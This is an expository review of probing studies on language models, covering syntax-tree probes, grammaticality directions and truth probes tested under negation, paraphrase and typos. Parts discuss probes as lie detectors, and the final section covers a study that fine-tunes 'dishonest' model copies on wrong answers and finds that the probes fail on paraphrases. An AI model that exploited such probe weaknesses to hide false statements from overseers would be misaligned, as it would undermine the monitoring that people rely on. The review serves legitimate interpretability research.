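The account explains why a model that predicts text well should favour grammatical sentences, but the critics still have a point that a model could pass by learning many narrow patterns involving particular words instead of a general rule. Defenders may also blame any failure on badly matched messages after the fact. Varying the verbs, the frequency of the words and the surrounding text guards against both problems, provided that researchers decide beforehand which pairs count as fair. Li and Kim instead trained probes to detect grammaticality in the models' representations.

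## Do syntax probes still work on controlled sentences?

Minimal pairs show which of two sentences a model assigns higher probability, but not how it represents their structure. To study that, researchers train probes on the model's vectors. The best-known method is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. The probe recovered syntax trees from the vectors of ELMo and BERT but not from simpler baselines, which Hewitt and Manning took as evidence that both models represent whole trees.

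### How the structural probe works

In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the chef has no food, although the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food". Linguists record such relations in a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* puts "chef" at distance 1 from "was" and "store" at distance 4.

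The structural probe tests whether a linear map can turn distances between vectors into tree distances. It multiplies each vector h by a matrix B and takes the squared distance between the results:

predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Researchers start from sentences with known trees and choose the B that minimises

Σ over sentences (1/n²) · Σ over pairs |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

where n is the number of words in the sentence and d(i, j) is the true tree distance. To read a tree from the predicted distances, they take the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

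"Dogs chase small cats" has three links. "Dogs" and "cats" both depend on "chase", and "small" depends on "cats". Suppose a model represents the words with these invented vectors:

dogs (0, 0, 0, 5), chase (1, 0, 0, 0), small (1, 1, 1, 2), cats (1, 1, 0, 5)

The last entry reflects meaning, so it is the same for both animals. If B simply drops that entry, the squared distances are:

| Pair | Tree distance | Before the map | After the map |
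|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| small, cats | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| chase, small | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Before the map is applied, the spanning tree links "dogs" to "cats", "chase" to "small" and "small" to "cats". Only the link between "small" and "cats" is correct. After the map is applied, all three of the tree's links are correct.

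The example also shows why the probe uses squared distances. Each link in the tree has its own direction at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distances add up along a path. Ordinary distances cannot match every tree. If three words all depend on one verb, each is one link from the verb and two links from each of the other two words. Every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three words.

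The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true links that appear in the spanning tree. Suppose a less accurate probe put "chase" 0.9 from "small" and 1.2 from "cats". The spanning tree would link "chase" to "small", and the score would be 67 percent. But linking every word to its neighbour, without using any vectors, also scores 67 percent on this sentence, so a UUAS is hard to interpret without a baseline.

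The score also depends on how researchers train the probe. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), a more conventional parser with equally few parameters and the same kind of representations scored 11.1 UUAS points higher than the structural probe in English.

### Nonsense words with real grammar

In ordinary sentences, words that are linked in the syntax tree are often related in meaning too. A probe could link "milked" to "cow" in "The farmer milked the cow" because the two words belong to the same topic. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes rely on such cues by using "Jabberwocky sentences", named after Lewis Carroll's poem of invented words. They took sentences from a corpus of web text and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with nonsense words of the same grammatical form, such as "povicated" for "enjoyed". The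 replacements leave the tree unchanged, so a probe that relied only on syntax should do as well on these sentences as on the originals.

They trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on representations of ordinary sentences from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both probes learn a map for distances between words, but the perceptron probe is trained to get the tree right rather than every distance.

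On the nonsense sentences, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points. With BERT, it still beat the best baseline built from static word vectors and word positions by 20.4 points, so it was evidently using information beyond word identity and position.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and gives all sentences of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for linking each word to its neighbour.

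Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes partly rely on meaning, so researchers should not cite probe scores as evidence about syntax. They draw no conclusion about BERT itself, because the weakness may lie in the probes. They didn't have enough nonsense words to also train the probes on nonsense sentences, which would be a fairer test.

They also warn that even a near-perfect score would fall well short of showing full knowledge of syntax. The probes ignore the direction and type of each link between words, such as subject or object. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without that information, and just over a billion with it.

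Nonsense words such as "povicated" are not in a model's training data, so the model may represent them poorly for reasons unrelated to the sentence's structure. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak avoided this problem by using real words in meaningless combinations. For example, "The company is being acquired" could become "The freezer is being adjourned". Each replacement had the same detailed grammatical category as the original word, and Chervenak chose words that rarely occur together.

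The structural probe's UUAS on BERT fell from 76.4 percent on 500 original sentences to 52.4 percent on meaningless versions of the same sentences. The original score is close to the 79.8 percent that Hewitt and Manning got with the smaller BERT, so the probe was working normally.

Automatic replacement can damage a sentence's grammar, which would also lower the score. To check, two people experienced in diagramming sentences compared 80 pairs, and both judged 68 to have matching structures. On those 68, the score still fell from 78.2 to 56.6 percent. Damaged grammar therefore explains little of the drop, and unfamiliar words cannot explain it.

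The drop was also larger for links between two content words, such as a noun and a verb, than for links between a content word and a function word such as "of". This is what one would expect if the probe used meaning. However, the difference was only just significant, and the probe also missed some links between "the" or "a" and a noun, where meaning should hardly matter.

### Distance, depth and attractors

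Nonsense sentences show that a probe uses something besides syntax, but not which kinds of structure it can recover. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, using Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and the larger version of BERT. They trained the structural probe and an extension, the polar probe, on ordinary web text. The polar probe also uses the angle between two mapped words to represent the direction and type of the link between them.

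They then generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary and checked whether the probes linked each subject to its verb:

| Type of sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Fillers | The mouse quickly and silently moves. |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves. |
| Centre-embedded clauses | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves. |
| Right-branching clauses | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves. |

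The fillers separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. When the verb came three words after the subject instead of immediately after it, the share of correct links was already about 0.4 lower. Adding adverbs between the subject and verb of "The mouse moves" doesn't make the grammar harder, so the probes evidently favour links between nearby words.

Depth, the number of links between a word and the root of the tree, had a similar effect. In the centre-embedded example, "fox" and "protects" are adjacent however many clauses surround them, yet the probes linked this innermost pair less reliably as the number of clauses grew. Distance still mattered more than depth. Within a single sentence of this type, the probes linked the inner pairs more reliably than the outer ones because the words in the inner pairs are closer together.

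Attractors led to errors even in simple sentences. An attractor here is any noun that might wrongly attach to the verb, whether or not it differs from the subject in number. With a single prepositional phrase, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns and produced more wrong trees than right ones. Results were somewhat better for BERT, which also reads the words after the noun.

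The blog post on the structural probe had reported a more hopeful result, that BERT's subjects and verbs stayed close despite several intervening nouns. But it showed only four sentences and left a thorough study to future work.

Surprisingly, an attractor hurt probe performance more when it agreed with the subject in number, whereas in agreement tests a mismatched noun misleads the model. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model that has to choose between "move" and "moves" after "The mouse by the cats" may wrongly choose "move" to match "cats". A probe that receives the finished sentence can use the ending of "moves" to rule out "cats" as the subject, but in "The mouse by the cat moves" the ending doesn't help because both nouns are singular.

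Despite these failures, the probes recovered links far better overall than the models' unmapped vectors or a word-distance baseline. But the unmapped vectors did about as well as the probes on links at a depth of 10 in web text, and on the innermost pairs in centre-embedded clauses, where the two words are neighbours.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the bias towards nearby words comes partly from the probe's training. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, so a probe can reach a low average error without learning much about long links. They also acknowledge that the models may represent deep structures poorly, or in a way that a linear map cannot capture. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly with distance than the structural probe did on the same vectors, so at least part of the problem lies with the probe.

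### Surprising words and meaningless sentences

A word's surprisal barely affected whether the probes linked it correctly, in either web text or the generated sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep structures. That inference seems hard to reconcile with the large drops on nonsense sentences, which are full of surprising words.

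However, a sentence with high surprisal can still be meaningful. In "She tuned her sackbut", the last word is very surprising, but a sackbut is an instrument, so a probe that relies on related meanings could still link it to "tuned". In "The freezer is being adjourned", "freezer" and "adjourned" have no such connection.

The range of sentences also matters, because a factor can have little effect over a narrow range and a large effect outside it. Web text contains surprising words, but the words around them are usually familiar and make sense together. The generated sentences use common words like "baker" and "rests", and almost any of their subjects can go with any of their verbs. Neither set includes sentences in which nearly every content word is out of place.

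The prediction may still be right as a comparison. Chervenak's 24-point drop is smaller than the 40-point drop from a little extra distance in the filler sentences. But the first figure covers all links in newspaper sentences, the second covers only links between subjects and verbs, and the models were different. Settling the question would require running both tests on the same kind of link.

### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

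If structural probes measure knowledge of syntax, models with higher probe scores should presumably do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on newspaper text and applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. To limit the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's context-free vector from its representation.

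They then fitted a line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + error

For the structural probe, β₁ was 0.133, so a score 10 points higher went with a BLiMP accuracy about 1.3 points higher. This relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). A variant of the structural probe gave nearly the same result, and β₁ was zero for a third probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on.

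Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Two of the three probes predicted accuracy on the agreement of pronouns such as "themselves", and the three probes showed no other significant relation. Even this result may be a coincidence, because a control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. That probe was trained to recover the similarity between words' GloVe vectors, which has little to do with sentence structure.

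The average tree score may be too blunt, since most links in a sentence are irrelevant to the error in its ungrammatical version. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", only the link between "prints" and "aggravate" affects which form of the verb is correct. Agarwal and colleagues therefore took four difficult sets and checked whether the probe found the relevant link in the same items where the model preferred the correct sentence. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models.

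This figure is hard to interpret alone, although it looks like chance. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of the pairs right and the probe finds the link in 50 percent of all pairs. If the probe succeeds only where the model does, both succeed in 50 percent of cases and both fail in 10 percent, so they match in 60 percent. If the probe succeeds in every case where the model fails, they match in 40 percent. With these success rates, the match rate must lie between 40 and 60 percent, however the probe and model are related.

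A test on whole sentences avoids this difficulty. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, the researchers compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs that the model got right with its scores on sentences from pairs that the model got wrong. The probe scored significantly higher on the first group in at least five of the 32 models for only 8 sets. For 41 sets, no model showed a significant difference.

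These results are evidence against using a probe score as a proxy for a model's grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval for β₁ of about −0.03 to 0.30, so a model with a probe score 10 points higher could have a BLiMP accuracy anywhere from about 0.3 points lower to 3 points higher on average. The sample has only 32 models, and most of them do well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation for a probe score to predict.

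The results don't show that the models lack syntax trees either. The probe has trouble linking subjects to distant verbs, and two of the four difficult sets place a distracting noun before the verb. A model might represent the right link and choose the right verb, yet still count as a mismatch because the probe missed the link. The probe also has an advantage over a left-to-right model because it receives the correct verb, while the model has to assign the verb a probability before reading it.

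Even a strong correlation would have been weak evidence that models use the trees, since better models tend to represent many things better. Testing whether a model uses them requires intervening on its representations, which Agarwal and colleagues did not do.

### A direction for grammaticality

Li and Kim looked for grammaticality, a simpler property than tree structure. They asked whether it can be read from a model's representation of a sentence, and whether the same direction in representation space works for different kinds of grammatical error.

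They studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters and read the vector at the sentence's final punctuation mark. They found the direction with a mass-mean probe, which takes the difference between the two class averages. They also fitted null probes to the same sentences with shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful if its accuracy was at least five points higher than the null probes' and the difference was significant.

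In the first experiment, they fitted probes to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, which contain many kinds of error, and tested them on the 67 sets in BLiMP. The probe succeeded on 13.4 percent of the sets with the smallest model and 94.0 percent with Qwen3-14B, and larger models generally did better.

These percentages measure how often probes succeeded, not how accurate they were. Since guessing is right half the time, a probe with 56 percent accuracy could count as a success. Average accuracy on English was only 66.6 percent in the five models Li and Kim selected for their strong results. The signal is therefore widespread but often faint, at least for a probe this simple at the last layer. Li and Kim did not search for the best layer.

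The probes do better when they compare the two sentences in a pair, as minimal-pair tests do. Measured this way, they were up to 13.4 points less accurate than sentence probabilities in small models, but up to 6.9 points more accurate in larger ones. Each method was better at detecting some errors. A model can therefore represent a grammatical distinction that hardly affects its probabilities.

Li and Kim's next control does more than shuffled labels to rule out surface cues. "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" are identical until the verb, where the second becomes ungrammatical. A left-to-right model cannot represent the error at "dogs", so a probe that succeeded there would have to be using something else. In the 40 BLiMP sets with a marked error, Li and Kim found no signal beyond noise at the word before the error, but they did find one at the error and at the end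 of the sentence.

They then fitted a probe to each of the 40 sets and tested it on all of them. At the end of the sentence, the share of successful probes ranged from 7.8 percent in the smallest model to 94.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding tests within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share by only about two points on average. A probe fitted to pronoun errors, for instance, can therefore be somewhat useful for verb errors. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the representation is partly specific to the type of error.

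### Separating grammar from probability and plausibility

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so the probes might have found a direction for probability. To test this, Li and Kim fitted probes to the least probable fifth of grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability would then learn the wrong direction and do badly on new sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. This answers part of the critics' case against minimal pairs, because the representations distinguish grammaticality from probability even when the two conflict.

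Another possibility was that the probes detected whether a sentence is acceptable in some broader sense. Li and Kim assembled 26 sets of sentences that differ in plausibility, truth or qualities such as how easily a reader can picture them, and tested transfer in both directions. These are the average shares of successful probes across the models:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Successful probes |
|---|---|---|
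| Grammar | Grammar | 55.9% |
| Grammar | Plausibility, truth and similar | 11.2% |
| Plausibility, truth and similar | Grammar | 11.5% |

The probes are therefore much more specific to grammar than to acceptability in general, but they are not completely specific. To see whether the overlap mattered, Li and Kim removed it. If θ is the direction for grammaticality and φ the direction for another property, they used

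θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²)·φ

which leaves nothing of θ along φ. When φ was the average direction for the 26 other sets, accuracy hardly changed. When φ was instead an average of grammaticality directions from other sets, accuracy fell to chance. This second result matters because it shows that the subtraction can destroy a signal when the two directions really do coincide.

They also tested the probes on implausible sentences, in which verbs have unsuitable subjects or objects. Probes fitted to plausible sentences lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on average, and 90.2 percent of the successful ones still succeeded. This contrasts sharply with the structural probe's results, although the tasks and the kinds of nonsense differ.

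One likely reason for the difference is the training data. The two halves of a minimal pair have nearly the same words and meaning, so subtracting the average for one half from the average for the other cancels most of the meaning. Structural probes are trained on ordinary text, in which syntax and meaning are correlated, and their training does not penalize using both.

Transfer across languages was more limited. Li and Kim tested it only in five of the models with the strongest English results, using German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. Probes fitted to sentences in the same language reached an average accuracy of 61.4 percent. With probes fitted to English, accuracy fell only slightly in two Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Therefore, only some models develop a direction for grammaticality that is shared across languages, perhaps because of multilingual training.

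The simple probe also missed some kinds of error in every model, and Li and Kim do not know whether the models fail to represent these errors or the probe fails to find them. They have not yet tested nonsense words, which revealed a weakness in the structural probe. Their results also do not establish a link between grammaticality and trees, since a model could register that "These dogs likes to jump" is wrong without representing the sentence's full structure.

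## Do probes for truth survive rewording and negation?

Li and Kim probed for grammaticality, which a reader can judge from the sentence alone. Judging truth requires knowledge of the world, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" are equally grammatical. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, presented evidence that a model's internal state reveals whether a statement is true, even when the model wrote the statement itself.

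*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes Azaria and Mitchell's probe as a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on vectors from OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, using statements on six topics, including cities and animals. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning what true statements about one topic look like.

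Marks and Tegmark used simpler probes and simpler statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so that few errors would come from facts the model hadn't learned. They also checked whether their probes detected probable text instead of true text, since the two often coincide. Truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned had a correlation of 0.95 for statements about the meaning of Spanish words, and −0.89 for the negated versions. Negation can reverse the correlation because the model still gives high probability to the word that completes the original statement, such as "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance where truth and probability conflicted, so the model must represent something about truth beyond how probable the text is.

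### AUC

Most studies of truth probes report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which Klubička and Kelleher also used for word pairs. For a truth probe, AUC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting as half. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

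An AUC of 0.5 means that the probe's scores do not separate true statements from false ones, and an AUC of 0 means that they separate them perfectly but in the wrong order. A badly placed threshold can lower accuracy when all the inputs change in the same way, but it cannot lower the AUC, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

### How negation reverses a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used Azaria and Mitchell's method to train probes on plain statements and found that the probes failed on negated ones. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" makes the statement false but keeps the topic and nearly all the words, so a probe for truth should switch its output from true to false.

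An example with two features shows how such a probe can fail. Suppose the first entry of a vector represents truth, and the second represents what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", which here means whether the city and the country belong together. Let the second feature be three times as strong. A mass-mean probe trained on the two plain statements has the direction θ = (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), which gives these scores:

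| Statement | True? | Associated? | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | (1, 3) | 20 |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No | (−1, −3) | −20 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No | (1, −3) | −16 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes | (−1, 3) | 16 |

The AUC is 1 on the plain statements and 0 on the negated ones. Yet the vectors represent truth correctly in all four cases, and a probe that used only the first entry would make no errors.

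If truth has strength a and association has strength b, the score of a true negated statement is

θ·h = 2(a² − b²)

The probe classifies negations correctly when a is larger than b, gets them backwards when b is larger, and cannot separate true from false when a and b are equal. Training on all four statements solves the problem. The average true vector is then (1, 0) and the average false vector is (−1, 0), so association cancels out and θ points along the truth direction.

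*Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but gives the opposite result when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, so it can fail on negated statements even if the model has a general representation of truth.

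### Depth and training

Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer and found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. They trained probes on plain statements about cities, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 of 32 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and they began to work only in the middle layers.

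At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the other. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the model rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

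Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same. In the formula, these stages correspond to b being larger than a, then equal to it, then smaller.

Probes also transfer to negated statements more often in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues therefore dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models instead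 of the probes.

However, they set a low standard for success, counting any AUC above 0.5. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a later layer might have given better results. The choice of layer, rather than the model or the type of probe, could therefore explain the poor results.

Training after the initial stage of text prediction can also change how a model represents negation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B, before and after developers fine-tuned them on example dialogues. Laubrock reports a measure called d′, which converts to AUC through the cumulative normal distribution Φ:

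AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

These are the AUC scores on negated statements about cities:

| Model | Probe trained on negated statements | Probe trained on plain statements |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2, after | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Apertus, before | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Apertus, after | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Before fine-tuning, the probe trained on plain statements mostly tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of negation, much as BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Laubrock found that the fine-tuning data contained thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false. These requests may have taught the models to combine a fact with a negation, though the study did not test this separately.

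The perfect scores in the middle column are weaker evidence than they seem for Laubrock's conclusion that the models represent the combination of fact and negation. In a set that contains only negated statements, a probe can get every answer right by reading association and reversing it. In the two-feature example, a probe that outputs the negative of each statement's second entry would score perfectly on the last two rows. Only a probe that handles both plain and negated statements has to find something more general.

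### How far a truth direction reaches

Some truth directions generalise well beyond their training data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", then tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In their two larger models, every training method they tried produced probes that were more than 95 percent accurate. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share so little wording that a surface cue is unlikely to explain the result.

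Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on statements about cities, including negated statements and pairs of facts joined by "and". The probe's average AUC was 0.96, and it rose to 1.0 when the prompt first asked the model to judge the statement.

Bao and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that a probe can construct a truth direction from any rich enough set of vectors. They gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained the same probes on its vectors for statements about animals. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

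Transfer was much worse when judging a statement took several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these statements, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the vectors contained information about truth that the first probe did not capture. On arithmetic with three operations, even probes trained on two operations had AUCs below 0.65. Longer problems also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the decline.

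The truth direction depends on the prompt even for simple facts. Adding "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities rotated the direction by almost 90 degrees. Different wordings of the instruction produced closely aligned directions, so the larger change seems to come from asking for a judgement at all, which may lead the model to process the statement differently.

Training on more varied data should help, for the same reason that mixing plain and negated statements helps. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single task generalised poorly and that probes trained on more than 40 datasets did better.

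### Why train a new probe on the altered text?

In all these transfer tests, researchers fit a probe on one kind of input and apply it unchanged to another. A failure is ambiguous, because the information may have disappeared or merely moved to a different direction. Training a second probe on the altered inputs helps to separate these possibilities:

| Original probe on altered text | New probe on altered text | Likely interpretation |
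|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The direction carries over |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information is there, in another direction |
| Fails | Fails | The information is missing, or too hard for this probe to find |

The table needs one qualification. As with the negated statements, a new probe may succeed by using a different cue from the original one.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes throughout. They wanted to know whether true and false statements remain separable when the text looks less like what a model saw in training. Their study covered ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families and more than 2,000 probes. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions paired with right and wrong answers, and changed the text in five ways:

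| Change | Method | Effect on simple statements |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random edits to characters | AUC fell as perplexity rose |
| Punctuation | A stray symbol every 25 characters, down to every 5 | AUC fell as perplexity rose |
| "Yoda" word order | Clauses rearranged, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | AUC fell as perplexity rose |
| Translation | Machine translation into French and Spanish | AUC fell, though perplexity hardly changed |
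| Negation | "Not" added and the label reversed | Almost no change in either |

The table shows effects for a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the text was by averaging the statements' perplexity over each altered dataset. They then fitted a line to the AUC scores, where a steeper downward slope indicates less robustness.

They compared three methods: a linear probe, a non-linear probe with Azaria and Mitchell's design, and the model's own answer. For the last, they showed the model six examples and asked whether a new statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score was

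P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but their AUCs fell as perplexity rose. The standardised slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one, although the paper's appendix gives the two the other way round. The AUC of the model's own answers fell faster, with a slope of −0.64. The decline was steeper on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where the non-linear probe's slope was −1.76.

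Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge that depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. Training new probes supports this conclusion more strongly than a transfer test could, because new probes could have learned the truth direction if it had only shifted.

### Did the text keep its meaning?

The conclusion also assumes that the altered statements keep their meaning, but five random edits can garble a short sentence. Changing one letter can turn "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but still labelled true in the dataset. Other typos can make a name unrecognisable. The study has no human scores on the altered statements, so we don't know how much a careful reader's performance would also decline.

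The results for rearranged and translated statements are better evidence because these changes should preserve the meaning, apart from software errors. But translation also undermines the use of perplexity, because it lowered the AUC without making the text much less predictable. Something other than unfamiliar text, as measured by perplexity, must have caused the drop. The model may represent these facts less clearly in French and Spanish than in English.

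Haller and colleagues tested perplexity as a measure by comparing it with how often six-token sequences from the statements occurred in OLMo's training data. Across 12 versions of the simple statements, the correlation was −0.69. This accounts for only about half of the variation, although they call the relationship strong. Their main finding still held when they replaced perplexity with the counts.

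Their choice of layer could also exaggerate the decline. They picked the best layer for the original text and kept it for the altered versions. If a model needs a few more layers to process a misspelled or rearranged sentence, true and false statements might become separable only after the layer they tested. Poulis and colleagues found that truth emerged in later layers for statements that took more work to judge, which makes this plausible.

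Haller and colleagues' new probe did well on negated statements, and they infer that Levinstein and Herrmann's failure came from the trained probe and not from the underlying representations. But the new probe was also trained on negated statements, so it could score well by using a feature whose association with truth is reversed by negation.

### Size, topic and correct answers

Among the models in the main comparison, Llama 3.1 70B appeared the least robust, with a slope of −1.53 for the non-linear probe on simple statements, and Gemma 3 4B the most robust, at −0.07. This seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models represent truth in a more general way.

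The slopes are hard to compare, however. In a simple regression with both variables standardised, the slope equals their correlation, so it cannot be below −1. Several reported slopes are far lower, such as −5.30 for the 70B model on MMLU, so they must be on another scale.

Slopes measured per unit of perplexity exaggerate the fragility of text that a model predicts well. Suppose typos double the perplexity of every text and reduce the AUC by 10 points. A text that starts at a perplexity of 5 loses 2 points per unit, while one that starts at 20 loses only 0.5, even though both have lost the same amount of information about truth.

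The results for different MMLU topics, all from Llama 3.1 8B, fit this pattern:

| Topic | Original AUC | Original perplexity | Average length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | 5.0 | 110.8 | −2.25 |
| High-school world history | 0.83 | 8.5 | 238.4 | −2.04 |
| Marketing | 0.91 | 15.4 | 27.3 | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 0.80 | 16.0 | 22.2 | −0.57 |
| Virology | 0.59 | 15.2 | 21.9 | −0.05 |

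Haller and colleagues were surprised that familiar topics were not more robust, and they suggest that larger training sets may not improve robustness much. But the topics with the steepest slopes tend to have low perplexity and long questions, so the table is weak evidence about how well the model learned each subject.

A slope can also be flat because the probe's AUC was near chance from the start. The AUC for virology starts at 0.59, so it could hardly fall. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their comparison of sizes for this reason. The same caution may apply to Gemma 3 4B, whose linear probe had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets. A probe that scored at chance on every version of the text would also have a slope of zero.

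Differences in perplexity cannot fully explain the effect of model size. On the same statements, the 70B model's probes declined faster than the 8B model's, but its own answers declined more slowly (−0.37 against −0.64). The larger model's vectors have twice as many entries, so a probe trained on the same number of examples may be more likely to fit irrelevant details. The slower decline in the larger model's answers suggests that its probes did not decline faster simply because the model became worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

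The representation was no more robust for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. When Haller and colleagues kept only those MMLU questions, the AUC was higher throughout, but the non-linear probe's slope was steeper, at −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all the questions. The decline is therefore unlikely to be due to the model lacking the answers. Damaged text remains a possible cause, because the model's answers were checked only on the original questions.

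### A perfect direction that failed on paraphrases

Paraphrases harm probes much less than typos do, but *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a severe failure on paraphrases. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the "honest" copy's activation vectors from the "dishonest" copy's with an AUC of at least 0.9997.

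Zolfaghari then paraphrased 106 questions in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the text into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of paraphrase.

This apparent extreme dependence on wording may not carry over to truth probes, because the probe's task was to tell two copies of a model apart rather than true statements from false ones. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes separated those with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning leaves a trace that a probe can detect whatever the training data contain. The traces from the two experiments pointed in mostly different directions, so honesty may still have contributed to the original result.

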